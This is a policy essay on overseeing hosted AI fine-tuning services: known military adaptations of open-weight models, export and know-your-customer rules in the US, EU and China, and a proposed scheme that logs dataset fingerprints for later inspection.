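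The stronger closed models still matter to people who only write prompts. A company could describe its task to OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra without training anything, and it would lose several months of progress if OpenAI banned its account. To enforce the ban, OpenAI would have to monitor prompts rather than inspect training files.

Fine-tuning can close much of the gap between a small open model and a large closed one on a narrow task. In *EdgeRunner 20B*, a 2025 paper from a company that makes AI for armed forces, FitzGerald and colleagues tuned gpt-oss-20b on 1.6 million records from military documents and websites. The model matched or beat GPT-5 in most settings on tests of military knowledge, including combat medicine and cyber operations. The company wrote the tests and sells the product, so the result needs independent confirmation. If it holds up, a military customer that is denied access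 to a large closed model might lose very little on the tasks it cares about.

### Military adaptations on the public record

EdgeRunner 20B, which is based on gpt-oss-20b, is one of several known military adaptations of civilian models. OpenAI released gpt-oss-20b as open weights, so it cannot see what others train the model to do. Tinker offers the same base model and could have run such a job. If each training record had 500 tokens and training made one pass through the data, the job would cost about $320 at Tinker's current price. Thinking Machines, which runs Tinker, would then have received the records in batches, and their military subject would have been easy to recognise.

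The best-known case is ChatBIT, which Pomfret and Pang of Reuters reported in November 2024. Chinese researchers, some of them at institutes of the Academy of Military Science, the Chinese military's leading research body, described the model in a June 2024 paper. They trained a 13-billion-parameter Llama model on about 100,000 records of military dialogue to answer questions and help with operational decisions. They claimed that it outperformed some models that were roughly 90% as capable as GPT-4, but they didn't explain how they had measured this or say whether the model was in service. A Meta executive doubted that so little data could have achieved much.

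ChatBIT is good evidence that Chinese researchers could train an American open-weight model without anyone's permission, though it is weak evidence that China's military gained a useful tool. Meta's licence prohibited military use, but Meta had few ways to enforce it because anyone could download the weights. Reuters did not say where the training took place, and nothing in its account points to a hosted service. The researchers had little need of one, since training the model themselves was probably inexpensive. If each record had 500 tokens and training made three passes through the data, the model processed 150 million tokens. Scaling NVIDIA's speed down for the larger model gives about three H100-hours, or $13 at Runpod's current price. Even at a tenth of that speed, the training would cost about $130.

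The same Reuters report described a second Chinese case, in which two researchers at an aviation company with ties to the military used Llama 2 for work on jamming strategies in airborne electronic warfare. Again, the model was open-weight and the researchers disclosed the work themselves.

Within days of the Reuters report, Meta announced that American defence agencies and their contractors could use Llama, and Scale AI, a company that supplies data and software for AI, announced Defense Llama. Scale AI had tuned Llama 3 on military doctrine, international humanitarian law and Defense Department policy, and it offers the resulting model only inside controlled government systems. Because Scale AI did the fine-tuning itself, the military's supplier saw the training data. An outside host could have seen the data only if Scale AI had rented that host's service.

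ChatBIT and Defense Llama would be hard to tell apart with an automated check, because both started from Llama models and used text about military matters. Meta considered ChatBIT a breach of its licence but had given permission for Defense Llama. To tell whether the use was permitted, a host that received either dataset would have needed to know who the customer was and which government it worked for.

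Developers of closed models have also adapted them for armed forces and intelligence agencies. In June 2025, Anthropic announced Claude Gov, models for American national-security customers that refuse less often when given classified material. Anthropic knew who the customer was and agreed to the work. An agency on good terms with a closed-model developer doesn't need to hide from the developer's checks, and one that the developer won't serve can use open-weight models.

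Some reported cases may involve no fine-tuning. In October 2025, Reuters used research papers, patents and procurement records to describe Chinese military interest in DeepSeek's models. One example was a military vehicle that the state-owned arms company Norinco had presented that February as powered by DeepSeek. That description doesn't show that Norinco trained anything, because a manufacturer can install an open-weight model and control it entirely through prompts. If Norinco did no training, even complete oversight of fine-tuning services and rented GPUs would not have revealed the adaptation.

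### Why misuse of hosted services stays hidden

The known cases mostly involve open-weight models, but they are weak evidence that military developers avoid hosted services, because these cases became public when someone wanted them to. The ChatBIT researchers published a paper, Scale AI and EdgeRunner had products to sell, and Norinco was promoting a vehicle. A customer who secretly tuned a model for a prohibited purpose on a hosted service would have no reason to publicize it. The public would normally learn of it only if the provider noticed and chose to disclose it.

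OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) and Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report* (2025) describe accounts that the companies banned for running fake social-media campaigns, developing malware, extorting money or getting jobs under false identities. In these cases, people sent prompts to ordinary models. Neither report describes a customer misusing a fine-tuning service, and no other provider's public threat report seems to describe one either.

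Some misuse of these services may be unreported. Providers may have found customers doing it and kept quiet, perhaps to avoid embarrassment or protect a detection method, or they may have failed to notice. The harmful jobs known to have passed OpenAI's checks came from researchers such as Qi and Egler and their colleagues, who announced what they had done. OpenAI hasn't published how many other customers it caught or missed.

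The public record could mislead analysts about where military fine-tuning happens. As an invented example, suppose ten military projects a year train on hosted services and ten train elsewhere. If half of the outside projects publish something and providers report one in ten of the hosted ones, five outside cases and one hosted case become public. An analyst who counted only the public cases would put the outside share at 83%, when it is actually 50%. The bias could also run the other way, since a secret project on a government's own machines may leave no public trace.

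Providers could help by publishing how many fine-tuning jobs they refused each year, for what broad reasons, and how many accounts they closed as a result. A report of zero would also be useful if the provider explained what it had looked for.

### Whom a refusal would still stop

People who favour inspection can accept all of this and still argue that it is worthwhile, because many people who would misuse a model are neither skilled nor patient and may give up after a refusal. There is weak evidence that refusals hold people up. The developers who complained on OpenAI's forum that it had rejected their files could have rented a GPU for a few dollars, but at least some of them first looked for a way to get the file accepted. They seem to have had legitimate projects and may have wanted OpenAI's models in particular, so they don't show how someone with a prohibited purpose would behave. *OpenAI’s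 self-serve fine-tuning availability*, written by a developer after OpenAI announced the end of its service, complained that the decision hurt the main appeal of using the company at all. Customers who value a service that much would presumably change their data to keep it.

The likely effect of a refusal depends on the kind of customer. Nobody has measured this effect, so the table lists a judgement for each kind.

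| Customer | Likely response to a refusal | Effect of the check |
|---|---|---|
| Company that would have weakened a model's safeguards by accident | Corrects the data and tries again | Prevents the harm |
| Amateur who wants a model that never refuses | Downloads one that somebody else has already tuned | Small |
| Criminal group with a programmer | Tries another host, then rents a GPU | Delay of days, and some records |
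| Small defence contractor in a country where the work is banned | Rents GPUs or buys a machine | Delay of days or weeks, and some records |
| Armed forces or a large contractor | Had probably never planned to use the service | None |

Inspection is therefore most effective against accidents. Amateurs are harder to stop than one would expect from the prices, because one person who can tune an open-weight model can publish the tuned model, and thousands of others can then use it without training anything.

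When a provider refuses a dataset, its records of the attempt may be more useful than the refusal, because they could help investigators who later find a suspicious model. A customer who doesn't expect a check may upload a revealing dataset, leaving the provider with the account details, the payment method and perhaps a copy of the file. If the customer then rents GPUs from the same company, as is possible at Together AI and Crusoe, the provider could connect the rental to the refused upload. The rental records would show when training took place and on what hardware, even though the provider couldn't see the data.

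This advantage would shrink as people learned about the checks. A careful customer would skip the hosted service from the start, or would test it with a harmless file under another name. The records also help only if the provider kept them, knows who the customer really is and is willing or obliged to hand them over. A provider that deletes the file when the job fails would have little more than a billing address to hand over.

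Researchers could roughly measure how many refused customers go elsewhere. A provider can see how many refused accounts return with a changed file and how many never run another job. It can't see whether those who never return gave up or went elsewhere, but researchers could survey them. OpenAI's closure is a good opportunity to try this, because it turned away many mostly innocent customers on known dates, and they have little reason to lie about where they went.

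## Laws and proposals that would use the provider's view

A provider's records can help an investigator only if the provider made them, kept them and has to hand them over. Fine-tuning providers currently decide almost all of this themselves. No law in force in the United States, the European Union or China appears to require a fine-tuning host to inspect a customer's dataset, record a job's purpose or report the job to a government. The American texts that come closest cover rented computing power, and their drafters had far larger projects in mind.

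American law already requires an online service that learns of apparent child sexual abuse material on its systems to report it to a national clearing house, though the service has no duty to search for it. A fine-tuning host would probably count as such a service. This is a precedent for requiring providers to report what customers upload, but only for files that are illegal to possess and usually easy to recognise.

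### The 2024 proposal on cloud customers

In *Taking Additional Steps To Address the National Emergency* (2024), the Bureau of Industry and Security, which runs export controls for the US Commerce Department, proposed that American cloud companies verify the identity of their foreign customers. This is a know-your-customer rule, which requires a provider to establish who its customer is before or while serving it.

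The proposal covered "infrastructure as a service". *Commerce Department Proposes Cybersecurity/AI Reporting and "KYC" Requirements for Certain Cloud Providers* (2024), an alert from the law firm DWT, quotes the definition. The service must provide processing, storage or similar resources, and the customer must be able to run software "that is not predefined". Raw GPU rental clearly fits. A hosted fine-tuning service probably doesn't, because the customer only chooses settings for the provider's own training program. Even Tinker may fall outside the definition, since the customer's script runs on the customer's computer and sends the service a fixed set of calls.

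The proposal would therefore have covered companies that rent out machines, which see the least of a customer's project, but probably not fine-tuning services, which see the most. Amazon, Google and Microsoft sell both, so they would still have had to identify many foreign customers. A company that sold only fine-tuning might have had no duty at all.

According to Gibson Dunn's *U.S. Commerce Department Poised to Dramatically Expand Compliance Requirements*, cloud companies would also have had to report when they knew of a transaction with a foreign person that "could result in the training of a large AI model with potential capabilities" useful for malicious cyber activity. "Knowledge" included being aware of a high probability of such a transaction, and officials could infer that awareness from wilful blindness.

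A foreign retailer training a model to sort its mail would not meet this test. A foreign company that tuned a trillion-parameter model on examples of software flaws might meet it, depending on whether adapting a large model counts as "training" one, which the quoted phrase does not specify. A company renting out raw GPUs would rarely know enough to report either customer.

The proposal seems to have stalled. A March 2025 copy of *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule (Department of Commerce)*, an entry in AGORA's database of AI laws, listed it as not enacted, and no final rule appears to have followed. DWT explains that the proposal was meant to implement two executive orders. President Trump revoked the one on AI in January 2025.

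### The 2026 rule on remote access to chips

Another American rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), took effect on November 19, 2026. It mainly targets Chinese companies that can't legally buy the most advanced American chips but have been renting them in other countries.

A supplier now needs a licence to send such chips to a foreign data centre if it knows that the centre gives certain companies access to "more than 12,000,000 'aggregate TPP'" (quoted in National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster*, 2026). These companies have their headquarters or ultimate parent in Macau or in a country under an American arms embargo, such as China, Russia or Iran.

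TPP, or total processing performance, measures a chip's speed. It is the number of operations per second, in trillions, times the number of bits in each number the chip works on. An H100 performs about 989.5 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers, so its TPP is

989.5 × 16 = 15,832.

The threshold is therefore 758 H100s. The s1 run used 16, with a combined TPP of about 253,000, or 2% of the threshold. Forty-eight simultaneous runs of that size would exceed it, because the threshold applies to the total capacity that the data centre provides to the listed companies.

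The rule counts capacity, regardless of how long it is used. At NVIDIA's benchmark speed, one H100 can finish the 10-million-token LoRA job described earlier in about seven minutes. A data centre that gave Chinese customers 757 H100s could in principle run more than 150,000 of these jobs a day without reaching the threshold. A very large fine-tuning job could still exceed it. ResolveAI reported using more than a thousand GPUs at times on Snowflake's service, and a Chinese company that used as many H100s in Malaysia would exceed the threshold by itself.

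A data centre below the threshold may still need a licence under an older rule. According to Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026), the bureau now interprets a 2023 rule as covering chips in any data centre where a company from one of the listed countries uses more than half the computing power.

The rule misses most individual jobs, but it requires companies to learn about their customers' customers. According to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026), chip suppliers must obtain and keep records of a data centre's customer checks, including who owns each customer. If the data centre won't provide this information, officials will presume the supplier knew of a prohibited use unless the supplier resolves the doubt first. The preamble, quoted by Holland & Knight, extends this to a customer outside the listed countries that is "training SI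 models for" a company from one of them. "SI" stands for "Super Intelligence", the current American government's term for AI.

A fine-tuning host that rents servers in Singapore and serves Chinese firms would be such a customer, so the data centre would have a legal reason to ask the host whom it trains models for. Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026) advises data centres to get statements about how customers will use the computing power, including for training, and to write audit and termination rights into contracts. None of these steps requires anyone to read a dataset. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *New US Export Controls Target Overseas Cloud Computing* (2026) warns that existing contracts may not entitle data centres to this information about their customers.

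One exception to the new control depends on purpose. A supplier doesn't need a licence if the computing is used only for a commercial recommender system, such as software that ranks products in an online shop, and the supplier reports the arrangement. A system that generates text doesn't qualify. Before a supplier can honestly use the exception, someone has to establish what the customer's models do. A host would face the same problem under a ban on military adaptation.

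The rule controls exports, so by National Law Review's reading it doesn't cover computing rented from a data centre inside the United States. The rule also removed a separate control on exporting model weights, which the government had announced in January 2025 and never enforced.

### Doubts about authority and the pending bill

It is unclear whether the bureau has the power to regulate remote access. Its earlier guidance was that selling computing capacity is not an export, because the provider sends the customer no goods, software or technology. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) notes that the bureau had supported a bill to give it this authority, apparently believing that it needed the legislation. The bill's Senate sponsors agreed that it did. The Office of Senator McCormick (2025) said that people could train models on controlled American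 chips remotely and that the bureau had "no authority to require a license".

The House of Representatives passed that bill, the Remote Access Security Act, on January 12, 2026. According to Baker McKenzie's *US House Passes Remote Access Security Act* (2026), it would let the government extend existing export controls to remote access if officials found that the use "could pose a serious risk" to American security or foreign policy. This condition is much broader than a chip count. A small fine-tuning job for a weapons programme might meet it, but the bill would only authorise controls, and the government would still have to write one that covered such jobs. The Senate had not passed the bill by November 17, and it will lapse if the Senate does not pass it before the current Congress ends in January.

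### Europe and China

The EU's AI Act puts its duties mainly on those who develop, sell or use AI, and a company that only runs someone else's training job may not fall into any of these groups. Customers who modify a general-purpose model can take on a developer's duties. European Commission guidelines from July 2025 set the usual threshold at a third of the computation used to train the original model, and the s1 run used far less. The Act also excludes systems used exclusively for military, defence or national-security purposes, so a ban on military adaptation would need a different law.

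China's interim measures on generative AI, in force since August 2023, make companies that offer generative AI services to the public responsible for using lawful training data, including in fine-tuning. The measures exempt organisations that develop or use a model without offering it to the public. A company tuning a model for its own staff would usually be exempt, as would a military institute.

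### Checks that companies chose for themselves

Companies have voluntarily gone further, though they too mostly ask who the customer is. Thinking Machines makes customers confirm that they aren't on sanctions lists. In April 2025, OpenAI began asking organisations for a government-issued identity document before they could use some of its models. That September, Anthropic barred companies that are more than half owned by firms from countries where it doesn't offer its services, including China, regardless of where those companies operate.

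Nvidia has applied a similar test to chip buyers. ABP Live's *Nvidia Warns Customers Of Legal Trouble Over China's Access To AI Chips* cites a CNBC report that the company won't sell to customers who rent more than half of their GPUs to Chinese firms. This limit is close to the bureau's reading of its 2023 rule, so legal risk may explain part of the policy.

An ownership test takes less work than judging a dataset and leads to fewer disputes. It would also have been the quickest way to tell ChatBIT's developers from Scale AI if either had used a hosted service. But it would not block a domestic company that works for a prohibited client, and it turns away many foreign customers with harmless projects. Companies can also drop a voluntary policy whenever it becomes inconvenient.

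Governments sometimes make such checks a condition of sale. A rule published on January 15 (Federal Register, 2026) allows licensed exports of certain chips to China only if, among other conditions, the recipient screens its customers to prevent unauthorised remote access. American officials would find it hard to verify this screening inside China.

### What earlier proposals leave out

Egan and Heim (2023) make the standard proposal for identity checks on AI developers in *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers*. They recommend that the US government set a computing threshold, adjust it over time, and require compute providers to keep records and report high-risk customers above it. The government would need enough expertise to design the scheme with industry and enforce it, and it would seek matching rules abroad.

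Egan and Heim's summary of their scheme does not mention fine-tuning. The threshold is meant to capture high-risk frontier development while burdening everyone else as little as possible, including nearly all customers of fine-tuning services. Lowering it enough to capture the s1 run would also cover a vast number of ordinary GPU rentals, and the scheme would lose the precision that they present as its advantage.

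Later work also emphasizes scale. Heim and colleagues, like Pistillo and Villalobos, leave out small fine-tuning jobs. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* raises concerns about small sites, but only as parts of one large run, whereas a fine-tuner needs just one small site. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* comes closer to addressing fine-tuning. It calls for finer-grained methods, which is an argument for looking at the places where data and objectives arrive.

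### A minimal reporting scheme

A scheme designed for hosted fine-tuning could do without a computing threshold and keep a small record of every job. It would have five steps.

1. **Identify the customer.** The provider verifies the customer's legal name and owners, and asks who will use the model and for what. The customer must update the answer if it changes. The American chip rule already treats a later change of use as something that needs fresh authorisation, so the idea is not new.

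2. **Keep a fingerprint of the dataset and grader.** A standard program turns each file into a string of 64 characters. Changing one comma produces a completely different string, and nobody can reconstruct the file from it. The customer, who usually has the file anyway, must keep it for a fixed period.

3. **Keep evaluation results.** The provider records the scores, the pass marks and the version of the test. Microsoft currently keeps only the verdict.

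4. **Report on stated triggers.** The provider reports a job if, for example, an owner is on a restricted list, the customer names a prohibited user, or it refuses to name one. All other records stay with the provider.

5. **Let an inspector check the records.** The inspector selects jobs, gets the files from the customers and recalculates the fingerprints. If they match, these are the files that the provider trained on.

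A low-level training service never receives a complete file, so it would need a running fingerprint. After each batch, its software would calculate a new fingerprint from the previous one and the new data, so the final fingerprint would depend on every batch and on their order. That fingerprint would not cover a grader kept on the customer's computer, so the customer would have to submit a fingerprint of the grader and promise that the training used it. A customer on Amazon's service could make the same promise about a grader that only forwards answers to another server, and the fingerprint would then identify only the forwarding code.

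Storing fingerprints of 500,000 datasets would cost almost nothing, since at 64 characters each they take up 32 megabytes. Handling the reports would cost more, especially if the law also made providers report every dataset that a content check flagged. With a 1% false-positive rate, 500,000 jobs a year would produce about 5,000 false reports. Reviewing these at an hour each would occupy about three full-time officials, who would still have to ask the customers what the models were for.

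The inspector must also look for jobs that are missing from the records, which is why billing data matter. Suppose a provider leaves out 5% of its jobs. If the inspector picks 60 bills at random and looks for the matching records, the chance of finding at least one gap is

1 − 0.95^60 = 95%.

If the provider omits only one job in 10,000, the chance of detecting an omission falls to 0.6%. Sampling can therefore reveal habitual neglect, but probably not a single job omitted as a favour to an important client.

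### A domestic firm and a foreign ministry

A hypothetical company in Ohio fine-tunes GPT-4.1 through Microsoft to turn radio messages into tables of vehicle positions, and says the user is a haulage firm. None of the American rules or proposals would produce a useful record of this job. The 2024 proposal would have required reports only about foreign customers, and the 2026 rule excludes computing inside the United States.

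The reporting scheme would work fairly well here. Microsoft could check the company's registration and owners, fingerprint the file, and store the test results next to the stated purpose. The weights would stay on Microsoft's machines. No trigger would apply, so the government would hear nothing at first. If a journalist later found the model in use at an artillery unit, an inspector could obtain the file, confirm it was the right one, and compare it with what the company had said. The company might have lied from the start, or won a military contract afterwards without telling Microsoft. Either would be a breach, and would be much easier to prove than a forbidden purpose inferred from captions or tables alone.

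The other customer is the defence ministry of a foreign country. Its engineers download an open-weight model and tune it on 16 H100s in the ministry's basement. There is no host to identify the ministry, calculate a fingerprint or test the model, so all five steps fail. If the country is under an American arms embargo, the ministry would have needed a licence for the H100s and probably wouldn't have received one, though it might have been able to use older cards or chips from elsewhere. Ministries in most other countries could have bought the H100s legally. The ministry's own government is unlikely to require a report, since it commissioned the work.

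An international agreement with on-site inspections would help only a little. Inspectors could put a probe on the power cables, as Gargiulo and Kulp did, and establish that the machines were training something. But if they asked for the dataset, the ministry could hand over a harmless one. In the basement, the ministry would calculate the fingerprint itself unless inspectors had installed a recording device that it couldn't alter, whereas at Microsoft a company other than the customer calculated it while the job ran.

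### Objections and replies

The 2024 proposal drew objections that would apply to this scheme too. It would have required providers to store foreign customers' names, addresses, payment details and internet addresses, with the date and time of each access. CDT, a digital-rights group, argued in *Department of Commerce “Know Your AI Customer Rule” Must Protect Privacy* that this could breach European data-protection law. CDT also argued that the reports on AI training would make providers disclose subscriber details that the US Stored Communications Act forbids them to release without a subpoena or other legal process.

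CDT suggested collecting less information, keeping it for a shorter time and dropping the compulsory disclosures. The scheme's first three steps could follow most of that advice, because the records stay with the provider until an authority obtains a legal order. The fourth step couldn't, because it involves automatic reports about customers. Those would probably need an exception from Congress, like the one it made for reports of child sexual abuse material.

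ITIF, a technology-policy think tank, warned in its *Comments to the Department of Commerce Regarding the Use of US IaaS* (2024) that hackers might target cloud companies to steal customers' identity documents. A provider could reduce this risk by checking a document and keeping only the result. A harder problem, which ITIF also raised, is that attackers already use intermediaries, stolen identities and other people's accounts, so a determined customer may pass the check under a false name. Jacob Feldgoise and Hanna Dohmen of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology supported identification in their *Comment on BIS Request for Comment*, calling it an important step despite its limitations.

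SIIA, a trade association for the software industry, objected to broad definitions and the burden of compliance. Egan and Heim answer this kind of complaint with a threshold that exempts most developers. A fine-tuning scheme can't use such a threshold because the jobs it is meant to record are small. It would instead have to make each record cheap to keep, and even then the cost would burden a new host with ten employees more than it would burden Microsoft.

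Trade secrets are less of a problem while the provider stores only fingerprints. Someone who obtained a fingerprint could still test guesses against it, which might work for a short grader or a public dataset. The customer can prevent this by adding a long random number to the file before the provider fingerprints it and revealing the number only to an inspector. The secret becomes vulnerable when the inspector opens the file. Inspectors could read it on the customer's premises and take no copy, but that might not reassure a customer whose competitors have connections in government.

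Feldgoise and Dohmen advised the bureau to hold back its AI-monitoring provisions until allies had agreed to complementary rules. Otherwise, foreign customers could choose a provider in a country without them. Supporters of a faster approach can point to the 2026 rule, which the United States applied to data centres around the world because they use chips based on US technology. If the courts accept the bureau's authority, the rule gives the United States influence over large foreign clusters, but much less over a host that needs a few dozen chips.

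Displacement is the hardest objection to answer, since moving a small job to a rented GPU costs so little. Applying the same duty to every host would at least remove the advantage of the least careful one. Hosts would also have to refuse customers only when another law requires it, so most customers would have little reason to leave over a few questions and a fingerprint. A customer with a prohibited purpose would have a reason to leave, and a company that rents out raw GPUs could carry out only the first step of the scheme without looking at the customer's files.
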